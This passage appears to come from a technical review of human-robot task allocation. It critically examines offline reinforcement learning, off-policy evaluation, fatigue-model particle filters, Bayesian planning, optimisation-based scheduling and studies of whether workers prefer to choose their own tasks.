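Twenty-six people who had not supplied training data then tested the resulting policy. Each played one mission under it and one under each of three comparison policies. The first was the random policy used to collect the records, and the second always left the driving to the robot. The third was learned from the same records but treated the classifier's output as the true state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. This third policy kept the person driving all the time.

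| Policy | Mean fires put out | Standard deviation | Lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9 | 9.6 | 4 | 20.0 |
| Learned as an MDP (always manual) | 22.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 22.5 |
| Learned as a POMDP | 23.4 | 5.7 | 14 | 24.0 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 5.0 | 9 | 27.0 |

Both learned policies beat the random one (p < 0.05 after correction for multiple comparisons). Angelotti and colleagues report test statistics but no standardised effect sizes. Their table shows a gain of 5.5 fires, or 31%, for the POMDP policy over the random one. This is about 0.7 standard deviations, ignoring that the same people played under both. Their test across all four policies corresponds to a Kendall's W of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the policy that worked best varied considerably between participants. Recruitment stopped once the estimated statistical power was high enough. If that estimate used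 the scores collected so far, the p-values are somewhat too low.

A policy that changes the driver at random every ten seconds is a weak baseline. The POMDP policy's lead over always leaving the person to drive was not statistically significant, although its worst mission was much better, with 14 fires extinguished against 6. Always leaving the robot to drive scored highest on average, and participants found it the least demanding and most fluent arrangement. Angelotti and colleagues set this policy aside because it turns the mission into a single task and an operator who carries responsibility should stay vigilant. That may be right for real emergencies, but the reward counted only fires, not the operator's vigilance.

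### Estimating a policy's results before using it

Before anyone tries a new policy on people, old records can give some idea of how it would do. This is off-policy evaluation. Its simplest form, importance sampling, counts each recorded decision more heavily if the new policy would make it more often than the old one did:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] × r

Here π₀(a|s) is the probability that the old policy made assignment a in state s, π(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the new policy, and N is the number of records.

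Suppose a foreman sent heavy batches to a worker 80% of the time and to a robot 20%. Of ten recorded batches, eight went to the worker and earned 3 each, and two went to the robot and earned 6 and 4. A new policy would send the robot 90% of the time. Each robot record gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and each worker record 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the estimate is

(4.5 × 10 + 0.125 × 24) / 10 = 4.8

compared with 3.4 under the foreman. But the estimate depends heavily on a few records. If chance had produced only one robot record, worth 5, it would have been 2.6, and with three it would have been 7.0. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) gives this high variance on sparse data as a reason to avoid the correction where possible. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N helps a great deal here, giving 4.6, 4.8 and 4.9 for one, two and three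 robot records.

For a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply and the method soon fails. In the firefighting game, with four equally likely settings, a recorded mission has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given plan for just ten intervals.

Singh and colleagues describe three alternatives. The direct method fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over the new policy's choices. It has less variance, but any error in the model directly affects the estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a Q-network on the records, much as deep Q-learning does, but its target uses the value of the new policy's next action instead of the maximum value. A doubly robust estimator adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors to the direct estimate, and the result is reliable if either the model or the weights are accurate. If a model of the heavy batches predicts 3 for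 the worker and 4 for the robot, the direct method gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9. One of the two robot records exceeds its prediction by 2 and the other matches it, so the correction adds 4.5 × 2/10 = 0.9 and brings the estimate back to 4.8.

### Choosing inputs and rewards from records

Singh and colleagues use off-policy evaluation earlier, to decide what information a policy should receive and what its reward should include. The work grew out of Singh and Heard's *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human Robot Teaming* (2022). There, they gave a reinforcement learning policy estimates of a person's workload in MATB-II, NASA's multitasking test, and reported preliminary results. In *A Human-Aware Decision Making System for Human-Robot Teams* (2022), they combined task and human information and validated the system on data from that test. The records of nine people used to compare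 task, physiological and workload inputs come from this earlier work.

In the dissertation *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Human-Robot Teaming*, Singh (2025) turned to offline RL because collecting human data in real time is difficult. Singh also introduced measures of how much a policy relies on each kind of input. By one of these measures, the MATB-II policy with every input relies 71% on task information, 19% on physiological data and 10% on estimated workload.

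Singh and colleagues choose the inputs by training one policy with conservative Q-learning for each candidate set and keeping the set whose policy has the highest estimated return. They first tested this method on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, where they could compare the estimates with actual scores. The policy trained on the original inputs scored 231, the one with two noise inputs added scored 94, and the one without the craft's position scored −15. The estimates, which came from fitted Q-evaluation, ranked the three policies in the correct order.

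Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both ranked the policies correctly within each group of three that Singh and colleagues compared, but not across the groups, so their conclusion that both methods ranked the policies correctly is too broad. Both methods rated the worst policy trained on records above random choice, although its actual score was −211 and that of random choice was −154. Importance sampling also placed a policy that scored −9 above one that scored 139. An allocator that compared a new policy with the one already in use could easily need comparisons across such groups.

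To choose a reward function, Singh and colleagues take one policy known to be good and one known to be bad, and prefer the function under which their estimated returns differ most. On Lunar Lander, the average standardised returns differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is the size of a computer's rounding error, so that test lends the method little support. On MATB-II, three candidates separated the policies almost equally well, and they chose a mixture of penalties for poor performance and rewards for good. Clear separation makes a reward easy to learn from, but it doesn't show that the reward measures the right things. A reward based only on output could separate a productive policy from an unproductive one perfectly and still ignore exhaustion.

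Nineteen people then completed two sessions of 52.5 minutes each. In one session, when the estimated workload was too high, a fixed rule automated the task farthest from the one the person was doing. In the other, participants used either the chosen offline policy or a version that kept learning during the session. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

| Measure | Fixed rule | Offline policy | Offline policy that kept learning |
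|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Response time to gauges and lights (seconds) | 12.4 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| Failure rate in fuel management | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Failure rate in radio messages | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

The offline policy was significantly better than the rule at tracking and at responding to gauges and lights, but significantly worse at managing fuel, which needs steady attention over a long period. Further learning improved performance on the radio task but slowed responses to the gauges and lights. The test used only the inputs and reward selected from records, so it can't show whether they produced a better policy than an expert's first guess would have.

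### Where the records run out

A policy trained on records of only nine or eighteen people could learn their peculiarities. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a larger group in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a study of advice to human decision-makers. They recorded 142 people prescribing exercise while a program chose at random among four kinds of help. Policies learned from these records improved accuracy in tests with 316 and 964 people. Policies meant to help people learn the task worked only for one group and only in the first test. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to the weak signal, since learning shows up only in later questions. The effects of fatigue and skill on a production line also appear late, so a policy may learn from records to raise output well before it learns to look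 after workers.

The firefighting study shows how much two small groups can differ. Under the same random policy, the original group averaged 22.1 fires and the new one 17.9. The classifiers' balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.60 on the new group. It was 0.52 in automatic mode with alarms, so the policy had little information about when a struggling person was ready to drive again. Part of the problem was heart-rate variability, one of the classifiers' most important inputs. The classifiers received it relative to a resting value taken before each mission, and Angelotti and colleagues found that this value varied eightfold between missions for one person in the original group. Recording more people would cover more of the differences between them, but it would not make a person's resting value more stable. The belief still contained some information, since its average over a mission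 had a correlation of 0.33 with the score.

Records are also limited by the policy that produced them. Random switching covered every setting in the firefighting game, but only in short stretches. The chance that it would leave the robot driving for all 60 intervals of a mission is less than one in a quintillion, so the records contain nothing like the arrangement that later scored highest. Logs from a real line have the opposite gap, because a foreman with firm habits leaves long stretches of the same assignment and no examples of the alternatives. Importance sampling can't weight a choice that the old policy never made. A workable compromise is to randomise only where two assignments look about equally good and equally safe, which sacrifices little output and fills in some of the missing cases.

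Another weakness of records made without a robot is that people change what they do once a robot starts to help. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested two methods that learn household routines and then move objects before the resident needs them. Scored against fixed records, the methods reached 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 means the robot made every useful move and no others. When the robot's moves took effect in a simulated home, the scores fell to 0.26 and 0.30, even though the resident followed a fixed script and only worked around misplaced objects. With a resident whose reactions came from a language model, they fell to 0.22 and 0.002. The language model is a doubtful simulation of a real person, but more than half of each method's total drop had already occurred with the scripted resident. This weakness applies less to the firefighting records, in which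 people were reacting to a machine throughout.

Privacy concerns are harder to address with better statistics. Heart rate and gaze can reveal illness or stress as well as workload, and offline RL requires somebody to keep these data for training, whereas a system that keeps a running estimate of fatigue can discard each reading after use. Angelotti and colleagues had informed consent and approval from an ethics committee, which is adequate for volunteers in a laboratory, but a worker whose employer asks for the same data may not feel free to refuse. One option is to record only task information. In the MATB-II estimates, this alone gave more than half of the improvement over random decisions that the full set of data gave, so the loss in performance might be tolerable.

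Finally, a POMDP learned from records is itself a simulated human. Angelotti and colleagues chose their policy after simulating 100 million missions for each candidate, using a model learned from 72 real missions. The model predicted the chosen policy's average well, at 23.8 fires against an actual 23.4. It was less accurate for the two fixed arrangements. Its probabilities imply about 0.59 fires per interval if the person always drives and 0.46 if the robot always does, but the new participants managed 0.38 and 0.43. The model ranks the two arrangements in the wrong order, perhaps because the new group struggled more often than the old one. Conservative Q-learning avoids building such a model, but its network must still estimate the value of assignments that were never recorded, and it produces no explicit description of the worker to compare with the real one.

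## The case for an explicit model of each worker, updated during the work

An explicit model of a worker can consist of a few numbers, such as how fast the person tires at each job and how fast they recover. An allocator uses these numbers to predict the worker's condition and corrects them when the predictions are wrong. It can then use the corrected model to plan assignments or to restrict what a learned policy may choose.

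Fitting such a model takes far less data about each person than training a policy. Xue and colleagues use a Q-network with 9.4 million weights, but describe each simulated worker with about a dozen rates. A few hours of observation is too little to train the network, but may well be enough to estimate the rates. Updating the model during the work also lets the allocation reflect changes from one day to the next. A welder who slept badly needs a different allocation that morning, and it can't be worked out from an average simulated worker or last year's records. A supervisor can also read the rates, and a worker can dispute them.

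The model still needs starting values. One method in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* sets rest periods by age, bodyweight and gender, which treats a fit sixty-year-old as a typical one. If the program keeps correcting the values, the group average matters less as the shift goes on. This approach assumes that the model has roughly the right form, since adjusting the values can't fully correct a wrong equation.

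### Estimating how fast somebody tires

PF-CD3Q, the method of Xue and colleagues, uses the fatigue-recovery model described earlier, in which λ sets how fast a job tires a worker and μ how fast rest restores them. It estimates both rates during production with a particle filter, which represents a belief by a large set of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one possible value of a rate. After every fatigue reading, the filter calculates what each particle would have predicted and multiplies that particle's weight by

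exp(−(reading − prediction)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the typical size of the measurement noise. Particles that predicted well gain weight relative to the rest, and the weighted average of all the particles is the new estimate.

Suppose three equally weighted particles have λ values of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42 for loading flanges. For a fresh worker, these values give a predicted fatigue of 0.259, 0.302 and 0.343 after one step. If the reading is 0.31 and σ is 0.02, the weights become 0.03, 0.76 and 0.21, and the estimate of λ rises from 0.36 to 0.37. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter copies those and drops most of the others.

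PF-CD3Q uses 500 particles for each rate, with a separate set for every combination of worker and job. A set changes only while that worker is doing that job, so evidence from one job doesn't carry over to another, and the first estimate for any job is the starting guess. In the simulator, a weak worker tires 20% faster at everything, so the method could have estimated a single factor for each person during the first job and applied it to all the others.

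The particles start within 30% of the initial guess, and copying them creates no new values. If the guess is 30% too low, even the highest particle is 9% below the true rate. The starting guesses have 20% random errors, so about one set of particles in seven should exclude the true rate. But the same bounds rule out very bad estimates. This may partly explain why the particle filter's error stayed around 0.1 when the readings became noisier, while two versions of the Kalman filter, which represents a belief by an average and a spread, diverged.

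### Removing tasks before the policy chooses

Before each decision, PF-CD3Q predicts how tired each worker would be after each available task. It removes every task that no worker could finish within the fatigue limit. The Q-network then picks the highest-valued remaining task. The program assigns that task to a robot, to the nearest available worker who can stay within the limit, or to both.

If a worker's fatigue is 0.80 and λ is 0.36, three steps of loading flanges would raise fatigue to 0.932, which is under a limit of 0.95, but four would raise it to 0.953. The program therefore rules out a four-step loading task for this worker. If its estimate of λ were 20% too low, the program would predict 0.937 and allow the task.

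The restriction also applies during training. The maximum in the deep Q-learning target covers only tasks that would be safe in the new state, so an assignment that leaves the only welder close to the limit gets a lower value if it blocks later work. The reward includes time, progress and completion, but not fatigue.

Xue and colleagues compared PF-CD3Q with D3QN, the same learning method without the filter or the removal rule. D3QN's reward instead included a penalty for overwork. The table groups the results for nine teams and shows violations of the fatigue limit per production order.

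| Team | Makespan, D3QN | Makespan, PF-CD3Q | Violations, D3QN | Violations, PF-CD3Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker, 1–3 robots | 1,551 | 1,565 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 workers, 1 robot | 1,194 | 1,293 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 workers, 2–3 robots | 1,172 | 1,183 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 workers, 1–3 robots | 1,116 | 1,116 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine teams | 1,282 | 1,300 | 0.258 | 0.011 |

On average, D3QN broke the limit about once in four orders and PF-CD3Q once in ninety. PF-CD3Q took 1.4% longer, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.219). Nearly all of the benefit comes from teams with a single worker, because D3QN hardly ever overworked anyone in larger teams. With two workers and one robot, PF-CD3Q was 8% slower, and only PF-CD3Q broke the limit.

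The removal rule seems to matter more for safety than the learning method does. When Xue and colleagues added the rule to ordinary deep Q-learning and to two versions of PPO, none of the three averaged more than 0.002 violations per order. Standard PPO's makespan also fell from 1,360 to 1,324. Xue and colleagues did not combine the removal rule with a simple dispatching rule, so it is unclear how much of the output depends on deep reinforcement learning.

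A separate rule also lets the user change the limit without retraining, for instance to protect somebody who is returning from an injury. Xue and colleagues tested the trained PF-CD3Q with limits from 0 to 1. It completed its orders in time without violations when the limit was above 0.9, but sometimes slightly exceeded the limit when it was lower. PPO with a separate cost for overwork hardly responded to the new limits, and its makespan stayed the same. The PF-CD3Q result is encouraging, but the training limit of 0.95 is lenient on a scale that ends at 1. An employer is more likely to want the tighter limits, at which the method was less reliable.

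Some violations are expected because the predictions assume ideal task times, while simulated tasks can overrun. Checking against 0.93 instead of the real limit of 0.95 would leave some room for overruns.

The test conditions favour the method in a more basic way. The simulator and the filter use the same fatigue equation, so the filter only has to find the equation's parameters, starting from guesses that are typically within 20% of the true values. The default measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.00005, while a resting worker at a fatigue of 0.5 recovers by 0.0074 in a single step, about 150 times as much. Readings this precise would make a filter unnecessary, because two of them, taken before and after a fresh worker's first step of loading flanges, would give λ to within about 0.03%. The filter's average error for λ under these conditions was 0.067, so most of it must come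 from something other than measurement noise, such as jobs that a worker had not yet done or starting ranges that excluded the true rate.

In the tests with noisier readings, which are more informative, the makespan and the number of violations changed only a little. None of the tests involved real workers. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a real line would first need accurate fatigue monitoring in real time.

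### Learning about a person through Bayesian reinforcement learning

PF-CD3Q fixes its policy before the shift and adjusts only the fatigue rates during the shift. Bayesian reinforcement learning instead treats everything unknown about the person as part of the hidden state of a POMDP, so the belief covers both the current situation and the possible models of the person. Planning with this belief accounts for what an assignment would reveal about them, as in the earlier example of the worker who may or may not be trained.

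Such a belief is far too large to calculate exactly. *BADDr* (Katt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to approximate it, called Bayes-adaptive deep dropout reinforcement learning. The designer first specifies a range of possible environments, including the people in them. The program simulates examples drawn from this range and trains a neural network on each to predict what happens after an action. Each particle in the belief pairs a possible state with one of these networks.

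To choose an action, BADDr runs many short simulations from randomly drawn particles, builds a tree of possible actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest estimated return. It then keeps the particles whose simulated observation matches the real one and adjusts their networks slightly to fit what happened. It plans again from the updated models at every step, so it has no separate policy network to retrain.

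*Coordinating and Incorporating Trust in Teams of Humans and Robots* (Amato and Marsella, 2022) reports that BADDr learns in hundreds of episodes instead of tens of thousands. In a simulated road race with nine lanes, an earlier Bayesian method needed a table with 10¹³ entries and ran out of memory, while BADDr handled the problem with a network of 512 nodes. BADDr did worse on a collision-avoidance problem where certainty about prior knowledge was crucial. A network trained on examples probably can't represent a fact with as much certainty as a table in which the designer has entered it directly.

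Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023), in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, reduce this problem by learning only what is unknown. A fixed, existing simulator predicts the robot's own movements, and small networks model the person. The researchers tried this with a wheeled robot that carried tools from a storage area to people at work tables. A second robot handed it the tools.

In the first task, one person needed three tools in an order unknown to the robot. The robot earned 100 points for each correct delivery and lost 1 point for each time step. It began by treating all six possible orders as equally likely. In the first episode, it collected all three tools before delivering any. In the second, it took two and went back for the third. By the third, it was fetching one tool at a time in the right order, which was the best strategy because the person needed time to use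 each tool before taking the next.

The second task had two people who needed the same tools in a known order but worked at different speeds. The penalty was 30 points for making the faster person wait and 10 for making the slower one wait. Within ten episodes, the robot learned to pick up two identical tools, deliver one to the faster person and then the other to the slower person nearby.

In simulation, the Bayesian method did as well on the first task after five episodes as DreamerV2, a strong general learning method, did after about 1,000. But DreamerV2 had to learn the whole task from nothing, while the Bayesian method started with a simulator of the robot and six candidate models of the person, one of them correct. The second task also had six candidates, because the two people could each work at one of three speeds and their speeds had to differ.

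With so few possibilities, the neural networks may have slowed the learning. The robot can observe which tools it is still carrying, so its first round of deliveries should in principle reveal the whole order. A table of six probabilities would then have been enough to plan the second episode perfectly. Networks become worthwhile when nobody can list the possibilities, but the experiments did not test that case. The experiments also kept each person's order and speed fixed, so they don't show how well the method would adapt to someone who slows down over an afternoon.

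### Scheduling people who are still learning

*Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020) estimates how each person improves at each task with practice. It uses the learning curve c + ke^(−βi), which HybridNet later used for its simulated workers. The program starts with the average curve for a group and uses a Kalman filter to correct it after each attempt.

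The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how much a person's times vary. Suppose the program estimates that a worker averages 120 seconds per attempt, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds for the uncertainty in that estimate and 20 seconds for the variation between attempts. If the worker takes 150 seconds, the estimate moves halfway, to 135. If the variation between attempts were 40 seconds, the estimate would move a fifth of the way, to 126, because one slow attempt would be weaker evidence of a slow worker.

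In a test with 50 simulated newcomers, the correction reduced the median prediction error from 24.7 to 19.0 seconds (23%). Liu and colleagues report a 60% gain, based on the average improvement of 13.7 seconds. The average is larger because the group curve was badly wrong for a few people, who benefit most from an individual model.

The program uses the estimates to search for a good schedule. It starts with a simple one, repeatedly swaps tasks between team members or changes their order, and keeps the best results. It rejects any schedule that is too likely to miss a deadline. Calculating that risk accurately took 201 seconds for one schedule of 75 tasks, so Liu and colleagues replaced the exact distribution of finishing times with a slightly pessimistic bell curve. The approximation took less than 0.1 seconds and added about 8% to the estimated time on average.

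The score for a schedule has two parts, its makespan and a penalty for repeatedly giving people the same tasks. The penalty favors schedules that help the program learn what each person is good at and that give people more varied practice. It is a hand-set substitute for the value of information that a POMDP would calculate.

Liu and colleagues tested three settings of the penalty on 90 people, who worked in pairs to assemble LEGO kits over five rounds while a robot fetched the parts. One group had no penalty, the second had it throughout, and the third had it only in the first half. The reduction in makespan from the first round to the last differed between the groups (p < 0.001) and was significantly smaller in the third group than in either of the others. The second group improved most, but Liu and colleagues report no significant difference between it and the first. Their results therefore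 do not fully support their conclusion that exploration maximises efficiency, especially as the third group, which improved least, also explored.

People in the second group rated the collaboration as more fluent than people in the group without a penalty (p = 0.023). But the robot also explained the new schedule differently to each group, saying either that it had based the schedule on their times or that it was going to mix things up and see how they did. The second message may sound friendlier, so the schedule may not be the only reason for the higher rating. The experiment had no group with a fixed schedule or an uncorrected model, so it doesn't show how much the individual learning curves contributed. It does show that a program can update such curves between rounds and use them with real people.

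### Planning with an optimiser

If the model is explicit, an allocator can also plan without any reinforcement learning. Lippi and Marino (2021), in *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Formulation for Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, write the whole problem as a set of linear equations and inequalities. Some of the variables must be 0 or 1, such as whether worker 1 does task 7, and others are start and finish times. A standard solver then finds the plan with the lowest

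makespan / longest possible time − total quality + total workload

while respecting the order of tasks, the available space and a minimum quality for every task. A person can do a task or supervise a robot doing it, and supervision adds to the quality.

After each task, the program replaces the assumed time, quality and workload with the measured values. It applies the same change to similar tasks, so if a worker takes 10% longer than assumed to place one cube, it adds 10% to that worker's expected time for the other cubes. It makes a new plan if the old one would break a constraint, if the cost of the remaining work has changed by more than 15%, or if new tasks or team members arrive. The 15% threshold saves computing time and spares people constant changes. But each measurement completely replaces the old value, so one unlucky attempt can make a good worker look slow. A Kalman filter like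 that of Liu and colleagues would move the estimate only part of the way toward each new measurement.

Lippi and Marino simulated an assembly with two robot arms and a human hand, which a real person moved with a game controller. The resulting plan is easy to follow. The second arm's quality for placing cubes was 0.7, below the minimum of 0.8, so the person supervised all four of its cubes and had to step in for one. The person also placed a cup, headphones, a keyboard and a mouse, which the arms handled poorly.

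In 50 further simulations with random changes in performance, replanning reduced the average cost from 2.62 to 0.91, or by 65%. This percentage means little, because the cost subtracts quality and has no natural zero. Adding 10 to both figures would leave the plans unchanged but make the reduction 14%. The percentage also doesn't mean that work finished 65% sooner, because time has little weight in the cost. Saving 67 seconds in an assembly that lasts more than eight minutes has the same effect as lowering the workload of one task by 0.1.

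Other planners use more detailed descriptions of the person. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe one that estimates energy expenditure from motion tracking, moves tasks to the robot when fatigue becomes unsafe and returns them after the worker recovers. Another tracks fatigue separately for several joints and gives the person tasks that use the rested joints. A single fatigue value would not show that a worker with a tired shoulder can still do work that mainly uses the wrists.

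Porghoveh, Carli and Dotoli (2026), in *Rolling-Horizon Task Allocation for Human-Robot Teams with Mental-State Awareness*, plan for operators who supervise robots on urgent tasks. Their model includes a fatigue index and probabilities for several types of mental state, and the program uses both to score plans and rule some out. With a rolling horizon, the program plans a limited period ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again with new information. In simulation, the method exposed operators to less risk and kept their fatigue lower than the baselines did, while task performance remained competitive. Its weakness is that it ignores anything beyond the horizon. A program that plans twenty minutes ahead is unlikely to rest an operator for a difficult hour that starts in thirty minutes.

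### Splitting a large problem by person

Planning for people whose states are hidden soon becomes impossible as their number grows, but in some teams each person works almost independently. *Adaptive Robot Assistance* (Dahiya and Smith, 2023) uses this near-independence to divide one large POMDP into a small one for each person. In the earlier example of six workers with nine states each, this leaves 54 states in total instead of 531,441.

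Their robot moves between workers who are assembling kits and suggests what to do next. It has to infer each person's expertise and its own influence over them. Without advice, a person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where cost is the person's estimate of the work remaining and β (unrelated to the learning speed above) is their expertise. A suggestion multiplies the probability of the suggested action by the robot's influence, θ, and the probability of every other action by 1 − θ, after which the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

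Suppose one action costs 4 and the alternative costs 5. A novice with β = 0.1 picks the better one 52% of the time, and an expert with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If both have θ = 0.9, a suggestion raises these figures to 91% and 99%, so the robot should help the novice. With θ = 0.5, a suggestion makes no difference to either.

At each step, the program calculates how much each person would gain from help, subtracts a penalty for moving to them, and sends the robot to the person with the highest result. In simulations with one to six workers, this reduced the number of human actions by 24% compared with no help, and by 12% compared with a robot that only responded to mistakes. The program also made 26% fewer interventions than that robot. People with low influence values received about 4 suggestions on average, while people with high influence values and little expertise received about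 32. This is efficient, but the robot may rarely return to a worker who ignored some early advice.

The full POMDP was too large to solve even for fairly small teams, so Dahiya and Smith could not measure how much performance was lost by dividing the problem. The simulated workers followed the same kind of model that the robot used, and a study with real people was only planned. The division also suits kits better than a production line, where one worker's delay can leave the next with nothing to do. The workers' problems are then no longer separate, and adding up individual gains will miss the delay's effect on the next worker.

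### Following what the person is doing

Merlo and colleagues keep a much smaller model of the worker. It tracks what the person is doing and what they have asked for, but not fatigue or skill, and the system allocates tasks only to the robot. A camera follows the person's hand and the objects on the table. If the hand and an object are close together and their movements share information, the system treats the person as handling that object. When the distance between the object and the assembly varies less, as measured by its entropy, the object is settling into place. The system then compares the object's final position with a reference to detect mistakes as well.

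A language model turns spoken requests into numbers. Each task gets a factor of 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do it, 100 if the person wants to do it themselves, and 1 otherwise. The program multiplies this by factors for distance, completed work and task order. The robot takes the task with the lowest product above zero, so a single factor of zero excludes a task.

Suppose two pieces have distance factors of 0.9 and 0.4, where a higher value means the piece is closer to the person's hand. The robot would normally take the second. If the person asks for the first, the first piece's product falls to 0.009 and the robot takes it. A misplaced piece gets a factor of 0.001, so the robot usually corrects it straight away. In a demonstration with one experienced user, the system recognised the person's actions, followed two spoken requests and moved a misplaced piece to the right position.

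Fourteen people then assembled two puzzle figures with the robot, once with this system and once with a program that assigned tasks to both partners. With the new system they finished sooner and spent less time idle (p < 0.001 for both), and they reported less frustration. The language model interpreted every request correctly. But the camera tracking was too slow for fourteen pieces, so an experimenter identified the participants' actions instead. The experiment therefore tested the allocation rule and the spoken requests, but not the entropy monitoring. People also placed 8.7 pieces on average instead of 7, which accounts for part of the time saved.

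### Explicit models and learned policies compared

The table shows how differently researchers have tested these methods.

| Work | What the model contains | Largest team tested | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Rates of tiring and recovery | 3 workers, 3 robots | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Tool order or working speed | 2 workers, 2 robots | Workers with a fixed order and speed |
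| Liu and colleagues | A learning curve for each task | 2 workers, 1 robot | 90 participants |
| Lippi and Marino | Time, quality and workload | 1 worker, 2 robots | One person moving a simulated hand |
| Dahiya and Smith | Expertise and influence | 6 workers, 1 robot | None |
| Merlo and colleagues | Current activity and requests | 1 worker, 1 robot | 14 participants |

A learned policy does most of its computing before the shift and then responds almost at once. The Q-network in PF-CD3Q takes about 2 milliseconds. The Bayesian planner of Nguyen and colleagues takes about 2.5 seconds for each action, which is fast enough to assign a task every minute but too slow for a robot that must react to a moving hand. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate the planner's choices.

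Scale is a greater obstacle for planning than for estimation. Updating all the particle filters takes 65 microseconds for one worker and 158 for three, so a hundred workers would need about 5 milliseconds at that rate. But the time needed to find an exact joint plan can grow exponentially with the number of tasks and team members. Altundas and colleagues give this as a reason for using a neural network, and add that exact methods often ignore changes in people's skill. Lippi and Marino's later framework, *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (2022), also monitors people's preferences, but Merlo and colleagues consider its computing demands too high for easy use during work. It is therefore sensible to estimate each worker with an explicit model and use a learned policy to choose between the many possible team assignments. PF-CD3Q does this, though only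 for small teams, while CommHG's learned policies handled 16 robots and 6 simulated operators.

This combination is only partly transparent. PF-CD3Q's output can explain why a task was withheld, such as a predicted fatigue of 0.953 against a limit of 0.95, but not why one permitted task was chosen over another. Workers need an explanation as well as a simple model, because even a fully readable rule may not make sense to them. In the study by Merlo and colleagues, the program assigned tasks using only distance and task order, yet fewer than a third of participants identified these as the reasons for its decisions.

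An explicit model also makes it possible to correct errors during a shift. If a worker tires 20% faster than expected, a particle filter can adjust the estimated rate, whereas a policy with neither memory nor an estimate of the worker will repeat the same mistake until someone retrains it. A policy trained on varied workers may cope better with a pattern that the designer left out of the model's equations, if that pattern occurred in training. But a program can check an explicit model's predictions, and if a worker's times stay far from them after repeated corrections, the program could switch to a cautious fixed rule. Lippi and Marino's 15% threshold is close to such a check, but it triggers a new plan from the same model.

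## The case for letting workers choose

An allocator has to infer a worker's condition from signs such as errors, task times or heart rate, but the worker often knows it already. In the earlier example of a possibly tired worker, the allocator detected signs of fatigue only after a failed task. A request for a lighter job would have provided similar information without the failure. Workers also notice things that the models described so far leave out, such as an old injury that has begun to ache or a machine that sounds wrong.

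Another argument for choice is that people may value control over their work even if the resulting plan is no better. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) point out that workers often draw a sense of identity and security from their roles, and may feel devalued when an algorithm assigns them tasks. In *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020) suggest that letting workers participate in dividing the work could be the key to autonomy, satisfaction and successful cooperation.

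Automation is called adaptive when the system shifts tasks by itself and adaptable when the person makes the change. On the production line, an adaptive system would take a worker off lifting when its estimate of the worker's fatigue got too high, and an adaptable one would do so when the worker pressed a button.

### Who decides, and who likes it

Gombolay and colleagues tested how much control people want. Each of 24 participants led a team that fetched and assembled Lego parts. The team included a robot, which could only fetch, and an assistant, played by an experimenter, who could do both jobs. Participants worked under three arrangements in varying order. They allocated all the tasks, chose only their own, or let the robot allocate them all with a fast scheduling program. The robot decided the order of the tasks in every case.

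| Who allocated the tasks | Time to plan (seconds) | Time to assemble (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant chose own tasks, robot the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Leaving the allocation to the robot cut the total time by 39% compared with full human control. However, 285 of the 347 seconds saved came from planning, and the assembly itself was only 11% faster. Participants allocated the whole team's work just once, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

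Participants were also more willing to work with the robot again if it allocated all the tasks (p < 0.001). Since that arrangement was also the fastest, smooth teamwork may have mattered more to them than the loss of control. But one participant who preferred to allocate the work wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

Experienced workers, however, preferred to assign tasks themselves in Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (2023), and were more satisfied with the allocation when they did. Twenty-five of them shared an assembly job from an electronics manufacturer with a robot arm. The division of tasks was predetermined in one scenario, and in the other the workers set it themselves on a screen with one lane for the person, one for the robot and one for unassigned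 tasks. They tended to give the robot manual tasks and keep the cognitive ones. A summary of the study, EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), adds that they felt more competent and in control when they chose.

Schmidbauer and colleagues stress that earlier experiments recruited students and other people on campus, who may never work beside such a robot. This could explain part of the disagreement, but the decisions were also very different. Gombolay's participants had to plan 16 subtasks for three team members, and the alternative was a near-optimal program. The assembly workers divided one job with one robot, and the alternative was a fixed plan that left them whatever tasks the robot did not take. The same person could consistently want to divide a job with one robot but let a program plan 16 subtasks for a team.

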